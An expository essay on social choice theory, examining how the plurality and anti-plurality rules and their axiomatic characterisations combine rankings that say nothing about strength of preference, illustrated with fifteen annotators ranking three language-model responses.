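# Combining conflicting rankings when strength of preference cannot be compared between people

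## What a set of rankings tells us and what it leaves out

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's rankings of the same options into one collective choice. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow recast it in terms of axioms and proofs in 1951. Electorates and committees face the problem, and so do companies that train language models, because the people they pay to rank a model's answers often disagree. A ranking gives the order in which a person places the options, but not how strongly that person prefers one to another. When one person prefers x to y and another prefers y to x, their rankings don't show whose preference is stronger.

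People have proposed many rules for choosing from rankings alone. Some count first places or last places, some add up ranks, and others compare the options two at a time. These rules can give very different results for the same rankings.

### Options, profiles and rules

An option is anything the group might choose, such as a candidate, a policy, or a piece of text. A ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst, without ties unless otherwise stated. A profile is the list of all individuals' rankings of the same options.

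The feasible set is the set of options open to the group when it chooses. It can be smaller than the set people had in mind, because a candidate may withdraw or a lawyer may rule out a policy. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) therefore states its axioms for every feasible set, so a rule must satisfy them whichever options remain.

A choice rule takes a profile and returns one or more feasible options. *Optimal Voting* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, a function that maps every profile, with any number of voters, to a nonempty set of options. If the set contains two or more options, they are tied.

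### Why totals of utility cannot be trusted here

Suppose someone tries to supply the missing strengths by writing down a number, called a utility, for how good each option is for each person. With two people and two options, the numbers might look like this.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 1 |

If person 1 assigns 10 to x and 0 to y, and person 2 assigns 0 to x and 1 to y, then x has the larger total, 10 to 1. If we change person 2's numbers to 0 and 100, both people still rank the options as before, but y now has the larger total, 100 to 10. Dividing person 1's original numbers by 100 instead would also make y win.

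If we know only the order, both sets of numbers describe the same situation, and a rule that picks x from one and y from the other depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Social choice theorists rule this out with an invariance requirement, which *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) states formally. Write uᵢ for person i's utilities. Two lists of utilities are informationally equivalent when each person's new numbers are u*ᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ), where φᵢ is any strictly increasing function, which can differ between people. The rule must then give the same result for both lists. Such preferences are ordinal, because only each person's order of the options carries meaning, and non-comparable, because nobody can compare levels or differences of welfare between people.

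If two sets of numbers put the options in the same order for each person, then increasing functions, one per person, convert one set into the other. A rule that satisfies invariance must give the same result for both sets, so it can depend only on the rankings.

### What each kind of comparison would permit

Amartya Sen generalised Arrow's framework in 1970 by letting the permitted changes of scale vary. The fewer changes are permitted, the more information the utility numbers carry and the more rules become available. To illustrate the two most famous cases, let option x give person 1 a utility of 9 and person 2 a utility of 0, and let option y give each of them 4.

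In an example with two people, person 1 has a utility of 9 under x and 4 under y, and person 2 has 0 under x and 4 under y. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities and selects x, by 9 to 8. Maximin, the rule associated with John Rawls, selects the option under which the worst-off person does best, which is y, since 4 exceeds 0. (Rawls himself applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties.) Adding 10 to both of person 2's utilities leaves each person's difference between x and y unchanged, and the utilitarian rule still selects x, by 19 to 18. Maximin switches to x, because the worst-off person now has 9 under x and 4 under y. If we instead take the square root of all the original utilities, the order of levels across people stays the same and maximin still selects y. The totals become 3 for x and 4 for y, so the utilitarian rule switches to y. The utilitarian rule therefore requires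 differences in utility to be comparable between people, while maximin requires levels to be comparable.

| Comparisons that have meaning | Changes to the numbers that leave the information intact | A rule that becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own order | A separate increasing function for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Each person's own differences | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Only dictatorship |
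| Levels between people | One increasing function for everybody | Maximin |
| Differences between people | One multiplier for everybody, a separate constant for each person | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels and differences between people | One multiplier and one constant for everybody | Both, and mixtures of them |

The last column assumes the conditions of Arrow's theorem, which are given below. The second row reflects Sen's proof that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another, on that person's own scale, is not enough to avoid dictatorship, because different people's scales still have no common unit. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, restate the result for engineers who divide up scarce resources such as grid capacity: without comparisons between people, only dictatorial rules satisfy the conditions, and no rule does if the designer also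 requires that people be treated alike.

The positive results come mainly from Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts in the late 1970s and 1980, and they do not always single out one rule. Comparable levels, for instance, also permit a rule that maximises the welfare of the median person, and Hall and colleagues explain that theorists reach maximin only by adding a condition that favours narrowing gaps between people. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) reports a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers that leaves essentially two rules, utilitarianism and leximin, when both levels and differences are comparable. Leximin applies maximin and breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The theorem assumes, among other things, that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on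 the result, and Sakamoto shows that a weaker version of this assumption permits a range of rules between the two.

### Can anyone compare satisfactions?

Economists have long doubted that strength of feeling can be compared between people. Narens and Luce (1983) quote William Stanley Jevons, a founder of modern utility theory, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Lionel Robbins made this doubt orthodox in 1932. As List reports, he argued that introspection does not let A measure what goes on in B's mind, and so "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." Arrow adopted this view. He thought of utility as "a psychic magnitude" and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), concluded that nobody can work out how much more strongly one person must prefer x to y to make up for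 another person's opposite preference.

Yet people make such comparisons all the time. John Harsanyi, the economist who did most to defend adding up people's utilities, imagined having a concert ticket to give away and wondering which friend would enjoy the concert most. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) opens with this example. Anyone who thinks the question makes sense, even if it is hard to answer, already disagrees with Robbins.

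List agrees with Robbins that rival assignments of utility can fit all observable behaviour, but rejects his conclusion. He borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that rival translations of a foreign language can fit everything its speakers do. People still translate, because settled conventions pick out one scheme. A convention can likewise choose between assignments of utility without being arbitrary, for example by linking utility to some observable sign of it. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, one candidate, from Daniel Hausman, is to give everybody's best option the value 1 and everybody's worst the value 0. In the survey *Social Choice Theory*, List points to problems with this convention, including expensive tastes and adaptive preferences, such as those of a person who has learned to want very little and would count as fully satisfied on receiving it.

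The two camps are closer than they seem. Robbins, in a comment on the economist Roy Harrod that appears in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". List agrees with the sceptics that behaviour alone does not settle comparisons between people and that a further assumption is needed. Rankings do not contain that assumption, so anyone who has only rankings is in Arrow's position, whichever camp is right about minds.

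How much it matters that rankings leave out strength of preference depends on their purpose. List's survey suggests that rankings alone are easier to defend as an input to voting than as a basis for judging social welfare, where a planner may have good reason to look for more information. Such information can be useful even when there are only two options. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that majority voting maximises total utility when everyone has the same stake in the outcome, but that when stakes differ, the group would have to weight each vote in proportion to the voter's stake to maximise total utility.

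Nebel (2023) raises a more technical objection in *Ethics without numbers*. Doubling every utility might represent only a change of unit, like a switch from kilograms to grams, or it might mean that everyone really is twice as well off. The invariance requirement treats the two alike, and Nebel argues that the arbitrariness of units does not justify this. He seems to be right about a planner who knows something about people's actual welfare. The objection is much weaker against a rule that receives only rankings, since the rankings are the same in both cases.

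### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which procedures turn every profile into a single collective ranking, and he set five conditions.

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible profile.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
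- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the collective one.

He proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no procedure satisfies all five, even though there are many possible procedures. In *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, Salles calculates that for three people and three options, with ties allowed, the number of possible procedures is more than 2,400 digits long.

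The proof shows that some single person must be decisive for every pair. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive for every pair. The first step shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for all of them. Suppose a group is decisive for x over y, its members rank x>y>z, and everyone else puts y above both x and z. The collective ranking puts x above y because the group is decisive, and y above z by weak Pareto, so it puts x above z by transitivity. The outsiders could order x and z either way, and by independence the collective order of x and z depends only on how individuals order those two. The group is therefore decisive for x over z, and similar arguments cover every other pair. The second step shows that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller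 decisive group. Suppose we split the group in two, and the first part ranks x>y>z, the second part y>z>x, and everyone outside z>x>y. The whole group ranks y above z, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts y above x, the second part has prevailed on that pair against everybody else. Otherwise x is at least level with y and so lies above z, and the first part has prevailed on x over z against everybody else. By the first step, whichever part prevailed is decisive for every pair. Splitting can continue until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

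The three rankings in the second step are a long-known example of Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. If three people each hold one of the rankings and vote on each pair of options, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and did not claim that a sensible procedure must always meet them. Practical rules violate some of them. Comparing options pair by pair satisfies every condition except ordering, as the circle shows. Rules that award points by rank produce a transitive collective ranking but violate independence. Suppose three people rank x>y>z, two rank y>x>z, and the options are ordered by their number of first places. Then x leads y by three to two. If two of x's supporters switch to z>x>y, y leads x by two to one, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

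It is debatable whether this is a defect. People can manipulate a procedure that depends on third options by misreporting where they rank z or by adding a z to the list. But the position of third options is one of the few things in a profile that might hint at strength of preference, and a rule that satisfies independence has to ignore it. Hall and colleagues describe a related tradeoff. If differences between options can be measured on each person's own scale, and the rule may also refer to one fixed benchmark outcome, then the rule may compare options by multiplying people's gains over the benchmark, even though their scales still share no unit.

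### Anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and unanimity

With independence or transitivity gone, rules multiply again, and theorists tell them apart by other axioms. Four recur constantly.

Anonymity means that the result does not depend on who holds which ranking. If Ann and Ben swap ballots, the chosen options stay the same.

Neutrality means that the result does not depend on the names of the options. If A wins and we then swap the labels A and C on every ballot, C wins.

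Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups both choose some of the same options, the merged group must choose exactly those options. For example, if the Paris office chooses A and B as a tie and the Nairobi office chooses B and C, the two offices voting together must choose B alone. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) justifies this condition on the grounds that an option that is best for each of two separate groups should be best for both together.

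Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, means that if everyone prefers x to y, the rule places x above y, even if people disagree about everything else. For a rule that returns only a chosen set, it means that y is never chosen when x is available. Some papers, including *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, use "unanimity" in a weaker sense that covers only the case in which everyone shares the same favourite. Ranking options by their number of first places satisfies only the weaker condition, because if everyone has the ranking x>y>z, x comes first but y and z tie at zero.

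A choice rule that satisfies both anonymity and neutrality must be able to return ties. Suppose one person ranks x above y, another ranks y above x, and the rule picks only x. If we swap the labels x and y, the winner becomes y by neutrality. But the relabelled profile is the original one with the two people exchanged, so the winner is still x by anonymity. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by returning both options. A group that needs a single winner has to add a tie-break, and *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) describes the two classical kinds. One gives up neutrality, for instance by following a fixed list of the options, and the other gives up anonymity, for instance by following one person's ranking.

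Reinforcement is the most restrictive of the four. H. Peyton Young introduced it in the 1970s and proved that, combined with anonymity, neutrality and continuity, it leaves only the scoring rules, which give fixed points to each rank and choose the option with the highest total. Continuity ensures that "a small number of agents cannot completely override the decision" of a much larger group, as *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) explains. Dropping continuity adds only rules that settle ties under one set of points by applying another, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024). Counting first places, counting last places and summing ranks are all scoring rules and differ only in the points they give each rank, so these four axioms don't determine which of them to use.

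### Fifteen annotators and three responses

A single profile is enough to show how much the rules' results can differ. A company has a language model write three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. It then asks fifteen annotators, whose job is to judge such text, to rank the responses. The set of responses an annotator ranks is called a slate. The annotators give the following rankings.

| Number of annotators | Ranking |
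|---|---|
| 5 | A>B>C |
| 2 | A>C>B |
| 2 | B>C>A |
| 6 | C>B>A |

Counting how often each response takes each place gives a second table.

| Response | First places | Second places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Some annotators rank Response A first and the rest rank it last. Hardly any rank B first or last. We can't tell from the rankings whether everyone finds B nearly as good as their favourite, or whether most of them merely dislike it less than the worst response.

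The rankings are consistent with either story, and total welfare depends on which is true. The same fifteen rankings can give any of the three responses the largest total. If every annotator gets a utility of 1 from their favourite response, 0.1 from the second and 0 from the last, A leads with 7, against 6.4 for C and 3.1 for B. If second place is worth 0.9 instead, B leads with 11.9, against 9.6 for C and 7 for A. If second place is worth 0.1 but all the utilities of the six annotators whose favourite is C are doubled, C leads with 12.4.

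## Counting first places: the greatest-happiness rule

In 1776 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong. Later utilitarians took this to mean the largest total happiness, which nobody can work out from rankings alone. In 2016 the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura suggested a reading that needs only rankings. A person counts as happy if the group chooses that person's favourite among the feasible options, and the group should choose an option that makes as many people happy as possible.

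This gives the greatest-happiness rule: choose the options that the most people rank first. It is the same as the plurality rule, by which British voters elect members of parliament. Write S for the feasible set and g(x) for the number of people who prefer x to every other option in S. The rule chooses every x in S for which

g(x) ≥ g(y) for all y in S.

For the fifteen annotators, g(A) = 7, g(C) = 6 and g(B) = 2, so the rule chooses A.

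The rule passes the invariance test because g depends only on the rankings. But Bossert and Suzumura's reading adds to the rankings a line between happy and unhappy, just below first place. If someone drew the line below second place instead, B would make 13 annotators happy, C 10 and A 7.

*Voting with Partial Orders* includes a result by Llamazares and Peña that, among rules giving one point to each of a person's top k options, only k = 1 respects unanimity. With k = 2, for example, x and y tie even if everyone ranks x>y>z. This is a fairly modest point in favour of counting only first places, because an option that everyone ranks below x can never score more than x. At worst the two tie, and a tie-break could settle that.

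### Four theorems about first places

Several theorems show that the greatest-happiness rule is the only choice rule that satisfies certain conditions. The four below all require anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, but their other conditions differ.

Richelson's *A characterization result for the plurality rule* (1978) added continuity and a condition called reduction. One option dominates another if everyone prefers it to the other. Reduction means that deleting a dominated option never changes the result. Ching's *A simple characterization of plurality rule* (1996) showed that continuity is unnecessary. When the sets of voters and options can both vary, the greatest-happiness rule is the only one that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and reduction (which Ching calls independence of dominated candidates).

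In 2008 Yeh replaced reduction with two other conditions, efficiency and tops-only. Efficiency is unanimity applied to a chosen set, and means that the rule never chooses a dominated option. Tops-only means that the result depends only on each person's favourite. In *A Characterization of the Plurality Rule* (2012), Sekiguchi kept tops-only but weakened efficiency to faithfulness, which requires that a group of one gets its favourite. Efficiency implies faithfulness because a single person's favourite dominates every other option.

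| Theorem | Conditions besides anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement |
|---|---|
| Richelson | Continuity, reduction |
| Ching | Reduction |
| Yeh | Tops-only, efficiency |
| Sekiguchi | Tops-only, faithfulness |

The last two theorems are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that second and last places matter, because tops-only ignores them. Ching's theorem challenges such a person more, because reduction looks harmless. It seems odd for an option to affect the choice when there is a rival that nobody ranks below it. Yet some well-known rules violate reduction, including the Borda rule, which sums ranks.

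### From dominated options to first places

Reduction and reinforcement together imply that the rule counts first places, even though first places aren't part of reduction's definition. With three options, we can see why by breaking a group into small parts.

Start with one person, who ranks A>B>C. A dominates B and C, so we can delete both, and the rule must choose A.

The next step is to show that two people with different favourites, say A and C, choose exactly those two options, wherever they rank B. If the person who favours A ranks B last, both people rank C above B. If the person who favours C ranks B last, both rank A above B. In either case we can delete B, and A and C tie by anonymity and neutrality. The harder case is A>B>C with C>B>A, where nothing dominates B. If six people hold the six possible rankings, one each, relabelling the options only shuffles the people, so all three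 options tie. Leaving out the people with A>B>C and C>B>A gives two pairs: B>C>A with C>A>B, for whom B and C tie, and B>A>C with A>C>B, for whom A and B tie. Only B is common to both results, so by reinforcement these four people together choose B alone. If the two people left out also chose B, all six would choose B alone, but they choose all three options. So those two do not choose B, and by symmetry they choose both A and C.

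Three people with three different favourites always produce a three-way tie. For the circle A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, this follows from symmetry. Suppose the first person switches to A>C>B, and two more people join, one with A>B>C and one with B>C>A. We can divide these five people into a trio with the original circle of rankings, which ties all three options, and a pair whose favourites are A and B. So the five choose A and B. We can also divide them into the new trio and another pair whose favourites are A and B. So if the new trio chooses A or B, it must choose both. If the second person to join has C>A>B instead of B>C>A, the same argument shows that if the new trio chooses A or C, it must choose both. The new trio has to choose something, so it chooses all three. We can repeat the argument for any further switch below first place.

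The fifteen annotators divide into two trios, each with three different favourites, four pairs with the favourites A and C, and one annotator whose favourite is A. Each trio chooses all the options, each pair chooses A and C, and the remaining annotator chooses A. Only A is chosen every time, so by reinforcement the whole group chooses A. We can cancel people in this way for any set of first places, and the option or options with the most first places always remain.

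Goto's *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) gives a shorter proof that works for any number of options. By Young's theorem, the rule must be a scoring rule, perhaps with further sets of points to break ties. Suppose first, second and third place earn a, b and c points. If one person ranks x>y and another ranks y>x, then x and y tie. Adding a new option x′ directly below x in both rankings gives x>x′>y and y>x>x′. Option x now scores a + b and y scores a + c. They must still tie, so second and third place earn the same (b = c). Option x must also beat x′, which scores b + c, so first place earns more (a > c).

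This also shows why Ching could do without continuity. Any further set of points for breaking ties has to satisfy the same equation between second and third place, so the result can again depend only on first places, which are already tied.

Goto's proof only uses new options that everyone ranks directly below an existing one, so it needs a weaker condition than reduction. Goto also shows that the Borda rule fails this weaker condition. If two people rank x>y and three rank y>x, the Borda rule chooses y, but if everyone then places a new option x′ directly below x, x wins by 7 points to 6. Reinforcement is also necessary. Without it, a rule could choose the options with the most first places when the number of people is odd, and every option with at least one first place when the number is even.

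### May's theorem and ballots that name one option

With only two options, counting first places is majority voting. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure that accepts every possible combination of votes, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if some people change their votes in favour of an option that is winning or tying, and nobody else changes theirs, that option is then the only winner.

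Merlin (2003) gives a short proof in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*. If equally many people prefer x and y, anonymity and neutrality require a tie. If one more person then comes to favour x, positive responsiveness makes x the only winner, and additional support for x cannot undo this.

*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) extends May's theorem to any number of options, provided that each voter names one option or abstains. Only plurality rule then satisfies May's four conditions, suitably restated.

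The fifteen annotators' first places illustrate the proof. By anonymity, only the totals matter: 7 votes for A, 6 for C and 2 for B. Suppose a procedure that meets the conditions chose C. If one of A's voters switches to C, C leads A by 7 votes to 6, and positive responsiveness requires C to win alone. But these are the old totals with A and C swapped, so neutrality requires A to win. The procedure cannot satisfy both requirements, so it could not have chosen C. The same contradiction arises whenever a procedure chooses an option with fewer votes than another.

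Goodin and List stress that they defend the plurality rule only for ballots that name a single option. They do not recommend such ballots, and they agree that collecting full rankings would be better in many cases. But they argue that many complaints about the plurality rule concern preferences that these ballots don't record. If we know only each voter's favourite, we can't check whether a majority prefers some other option to the winner, or how people would vote if an option dropped out. They also think that changing how officials count votes is often easier than changing how millions of people cast them. If voters may instead approve of as many options as they like, a similar argument supports approval voting, which chooses the option with the most approvals.

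The fifteen annotators ranked all three responses, so this defence doesn't apply here. If the company had asked each annotator only for the best response, counting first places would, by the theorem, be the only rule that meets May's conditions. But the company could ask for full rankings instead, which is much easier than changing a country's ballots.

### Does an equal count assume equal gains?

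We would get the same totals of 7, 6 and 2 if we gave each annotator a utility of 1 from their favourite response and 0 from the others, then added the utilities. A critic could conclude that the greatest-happiness rule does compare welfare between annotators, because it seems to treat each annotator's gain from getting their favourite as equal.

A defender can reply that the 1s are votes rather than amounts of welfare. In Merlin's account, anonymity implies that each individual has the same power, but people with the same power can still gain very different amounts. If the six annotators whose favourite is C cared a thousand times as much about the outcome as anyone else, A would still win with 7 first places. Counting first places can't take that difference into account, as a rule that compared gains would have to.

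Votes could also be unequal without comparing people's welfare. Goto describes a rule that gives people fixed, unequal weights and chooses the option with the largest weighted number of first places. The rule satisfies neutrality and reinforcement but not anonymity, and it uses no more information about strength of preference than the ordinary count does. Not knowing whose preference is stronger therefore isn't enough to justify one vote each. We also need the judgment that everyone should have an equal say. That judgment is attractive in an election, but Goodin and List point out that it may not suit every expert panel.

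The reply succeeds as a defence of the rule, but it doesn't show that A produces more happiness than C. The rankings show only that more annotators put A first than put any other response first. Bentham's phrase makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

The company could ask people how strong their preferences are, but Arrow thought there was no reliable way to find this out. He thought we can discover only whether someone prefers x to y, by offering them the choice. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, support him with a theorem that voting rules based on intensities cannot be strategy-proof, so people can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. This is a reason to distrust reported intensities, but it gives little support to counting first places in particular, because that rule can reward misreporting too.

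### A winner that most annotators rank last

If more than half the people share a favourite, the greatest-happiness rule always picks it. No other scoring rule guarantees this. For example, if second place earned even a small fraction of a point, y would win in a large group where barely more than half rank x>y>z and the rest rank y>z>x.

The rule does much worse with the fifteen annotators, where no response has a majority of first places. Eight of them rank A last, so a majority prefers both B and C to A. A still wins with 7 first places because those eight split theirs, 6 for C and 2 for B.

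Suppose the company withdraws B because it contains a factual error. The two annotators who ranked B>C>A now have C in first place, so C beats A by 8 to 7. Removing a losing option has changed the winner from A to C, although no annotator has changed how they rank those two. If the company withdraws C instead, B beats A, also by 8 to 7.

Reduction does not help here, because neither A nor C dominates B. Eight annotators prefer B to A, and seven prefer B to C. Removing an undominated option can change someone's favourite, but removing a dominated one cannot, because it never has any first places.

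Deleting B also raises a problem for Bossert and Suzumura's reading of Bentham. While B is available, the two annotators whose favourite is B do not count as happy with C. Once B is deleted, they do, although they like C no better than before. This makes sense if being happy means that no available option would have been better, but it is much less convincing as a description of how well off people are.

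Near-copies cause a similar problem. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer candidate a to candidate b, and 38 prefer b to a. When a similar candidate a₂ enters, 28 of a's supporters still rank a first and 34 rank a₂ first, so b wins with 38 votes. This is consistent with Goto's theorem, which singles out the plurality rule by its resistance to copies, because Goto's condition covers only copies that everyone ranks below the original, and these take no first places.

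Replacing the plurality rule with another scoring rule wouldn't completely solve the problem. Goto considers copies that a fixed share of the voters, some but not all, rank below the original. Among scoring rules that work for four or more options, only the trivial rule, which always chooses every option, is sure to leave the choice among the original options unchanged when such copies are added.

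Split votes also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the two annotators who rank B>C>A put C first instead, C beats A by 8 to 7, and they prefer C to A. Goodin and List note that the plurality rule gives people an incentive to vote for whichever they prefer of the two options most likely to win. They add that all reasonable procedures for more than two options are open to some strategic voting. This matters for the greatest-happiness rule because, if people put a likely winner first instead of their real favourite, the number of first places no longer shows how many people get the option they like best.

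## Counting last places: the least-unhappiness rule

Bossert and Suzumura paired their reading of Bentham with a second principle, based on the bottom of each ranking instead of the top. Under this principle, a person counts as unhappy if the group chooses the feasible option they like least, and the group should choose an option that makes as few people unhappy as possible.

This gives the least-unhappiness rule: choose the options that the fewest people rank last. Voting theorists also call it the anti-plurality, inverse plurality or veto rule. Write ℓ(x) for the number of people who prefer every other option in the feasible set S to x. The rule chooses every x in S for which

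ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(y) for all y in S.

For the fifteen annotators, ℓ(B) = 2, ℓ(C) = 5 and ℓ(A) = 8, so the rule chooses B. Counting first places put the three responses in the reverse order.

With only two options, the greatest-happiness and least-unhappiness rules are both majority voting, since anyone who doesn't get their first choice gets their last. The rules become less alike as the number of options grows. With forty options, the greatest-happiness rule counts a person as happy only if they get their first choice, and the least-unhappiness rule counts a person as unhappy only if they get their fortieth.

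### How far the rule follows Rawls

Bossert and Suzumura proposed the principle in the spirit of Rawls's maximin, which requires comparing welfare levels between people to identify who is worst off. The least-unhappiness rule is instead based on each person's own worst option, which can be read from their ranking alone.

Suppose we could compare utility levels between people. The two annotators who rank B last would get a utility of 0 from B and at least 5 from A or C, and everyone else would get at least 5 from any response. Maximin rejects B because it leaves two people at 0. The least-unhappiness rule chooses B because only two people rank it last, compared with five or eight for the other responses. Its choice does not depend on how badly off those two people are, or whether they are worse off than anyone else.

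Maximin also doesn't take into account how many people prefer each option. If fourteen people prefer x to y and one person prefers y, maximin chooses y whenever that one person would be worse off under x than anybody would be under y. The least-unhappiness rule chooses x, by fourteen to one. So it lacks the special protection for one person who would suffer badly that draws many people to Rawls's principle.

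A person's worst option also depends on what else is available. If the company withdraws A, six of the eight annotators who ranked it last now rank B last, and the other two rank C last. B then has 8 last places and C has 7, so the winner changes from B to C. Six more people count as unhappy with B, although they like it as much as before. The greatest-happiness rule has the same problem, since who counts as happy also depends on the available options.

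### Six conditions that leave only this rule

Bossert and Suzumura's main theorem is that, among choice rules that work for any group of people and any feasible set, only the least-unhappiness rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and three further conditions. In the definitions below, f(Rᵢ, S) is what a rule f chooses from the feasible set S when the group consists only of person i, whose ranking is Rᵢ.

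- Individual-equality independence: the group's choice depends only on what the rule would choose for each member alone. If f(Rᵢ, S) = f(R′ᵢ, S) for every person i, then replacing every Rᵢ by R′ᵢ does not change the group's choice from S.
- Single-agent monotonicity: if one person chooses between two options, the rule chooses the one that this person prefers.
- Single-agent expansion: suppose one person faces a set S of at least two options, and a new option x arrives that this person prefers to everything in S. The rule then chooses x together with whatever it chose before, so f(Rᵢ, S ∪ {x}) = f(Rᵢ, S) ∪ {x}.

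The last two conditions determine what the rule chooses for a group of one. If a person ranks A>B>C and only B and C are available, the rule chooses B by single-agent monotonicity. If we then add A, which this person prefers to both, the rule chooses A and B by single-agent expansion. The same step applies each time we add a better option, so the rule always chooses everything except the person's last choice.

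The rule's choice for a single person therefore shows only which option that person ranks last. Individual-equality independence then implies that a group's choice can depend only on which option each member ranks last, and anonymity narrows this to how many members rank each option last.

When three people each rank a different option last, relabeling the options only shuffles the last places among them, so by anonymity and neutrality all three options tie. The fifteen annotators can be split into two such trios and nine others, of whom six rank A last and three rank C last. The rule chooses B and C for each of the six alone, and A and B for each of the three alone. B is the only option common to all these choices, so by reinforcement the rule chooses B for the nine. It chooses all three options for each trio, so adding the trios back leaves B as the choice for all fifteen.

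The same steps work for any group. We can remove sets of people who between them put each option last once, until some option has no last places left. Each person who remains would accept that option if choosing alone, so by reinforcement the group chooses exactly the options that nobody remaining ranks last. These are the options that had the fewest last places in the original group. If nobody remains, all the options tie.

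### Which conditions do the work?

If we drop one of the conditions, another rule usually satisfies the rest. Without anonymity, we can count one person's last place twice. Without neutrality, we can pick out one option in advance and make it lose whenever it ties with a single rival. A rule that gives the usual result for one person but returns every option for any larger group violates only reinforcement. For one person who ranks x>y>z, it returns x and y, and for another who ranks x>z>y, it returns x and z. Reinforcement then requires it to return only x for the two together, but it returns all three. A rule that always returns every option, even for one person with two options, violates only single-agent monotonicity.

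The greatest-happiness rule, which counts first places, satisfies every condition in this theorem except single-agent expansion, so only that condition separates it from counting last places. The rule depends only on what each person would choose alone, which under this rule is that person's favourite. Between two options, it gives a lone person the one they prefer. For a lone person who ranks A>B>C, it therefore chooses B from B and C, but only A once A is added. Single-agent expansion requires it to keep B as well.

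Bossert and Suzumura also offer a rule that is supposed to violate only individual-equality independence, but it must violate another condition too. The rule breaks ties in last places by counting second-to-last places, then third-to-last places, and so on. If this tie-break applies to a lone person who ranks A>B>C, the rule chooses only A, which violates single-agent expansion. If it applies only to larger groups, the rule chooses A and B for each of two people who rank A>B>C, but only A for the two together, which violates reinforcement.

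Individual-equality independence makes the proof short and elementary, but the other five conditions already imply it. By Young's theorem, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement are scoring rules, perhaps with further sets of points to break ties. When there is only one person, the rule chooses every option except the one that person ranks last. All places except the last must therefore earn equal points under every set, so only last places can affect the result.

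The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on single-agent expansion, which is hard to accept as a general principle. It requires the rule to choose both A and B for a single person who could have either and prefers A. Sekiguchi's faithfulness condition instead requires the rule to choose only that person's favourite. A defender can say that the rule is meant to exclude bad options and that the chosen set lists the acceptable ones. That aim is coherent, but someone who doesn't already share it has little reason to accept single-agent expansion, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the rule than for justifying it.

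### Reshuffling the top, and the power to block

Older theorems derive the same rule from different sets of conditions. According to Merlin, Salvador Barberà and Bhaskar Dutta published the first one in 1982, in the appendix of a paper on a different subject. They combined anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement with monotonicity and top-invariance. Monotonicity means that if a person moves a chosen option up and changes nothing else, the rule still chooses it. Top-invariance means that a chosen option stays chosen if a person reorders the options they rank above it.

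Top-invariance requires every place above the last to earn the same number of points. Suppose instead that first place earned more than second, and that a person ranked B first, C second and the winner last. If C were close behind the winner, swapping B and C could give C enough extra points to overtake it, which top-invariance forbids. Monotonicity then prevents the last place from earning more than the others. This leaves only the least-unhappiness rule and the trivial rule that always returns every option.

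*Voting with Partial Orders* lists two more sets of axioms. Kurihara's, from 2018, are the last-place counterpart of Sekiguchi's axioms for first places. They require that the result depend only on last places and that a group of one never get its last choice. The second condition is much easier to accept than single-agent expansion, but the first is just the assumption that nothing above last place matters.

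Baharad and Nitzan (2005), in *The inverse plurality rule*, took a different approach, using a condition called minimal veto alongside anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. *Voting with Partial Orders* summarises minimal veto as giving veto power to every minority group. This cannot mean every minority however small, because in the example with fifteen people and three responses, no scoring rule gives veto power even to every group of five.

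To check this, let first, second and last place be worth 1, s and 0 points, with s between 0 and 1. Suppose five annotators want to block A and the other ten rank A first. Of those ten, five rank B second and five rank C second. A gets 10 points from the ten. B gets 5s points from them, which is at most 5, and at most 5 more from the five opponents. B therefore cannot overtake A, and neither can C.

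Six annotators can always block A under the least-unhappiness rule by ranking it last. The other nine have nine last places between them, so B or C gets at most four, fewer than A's six.

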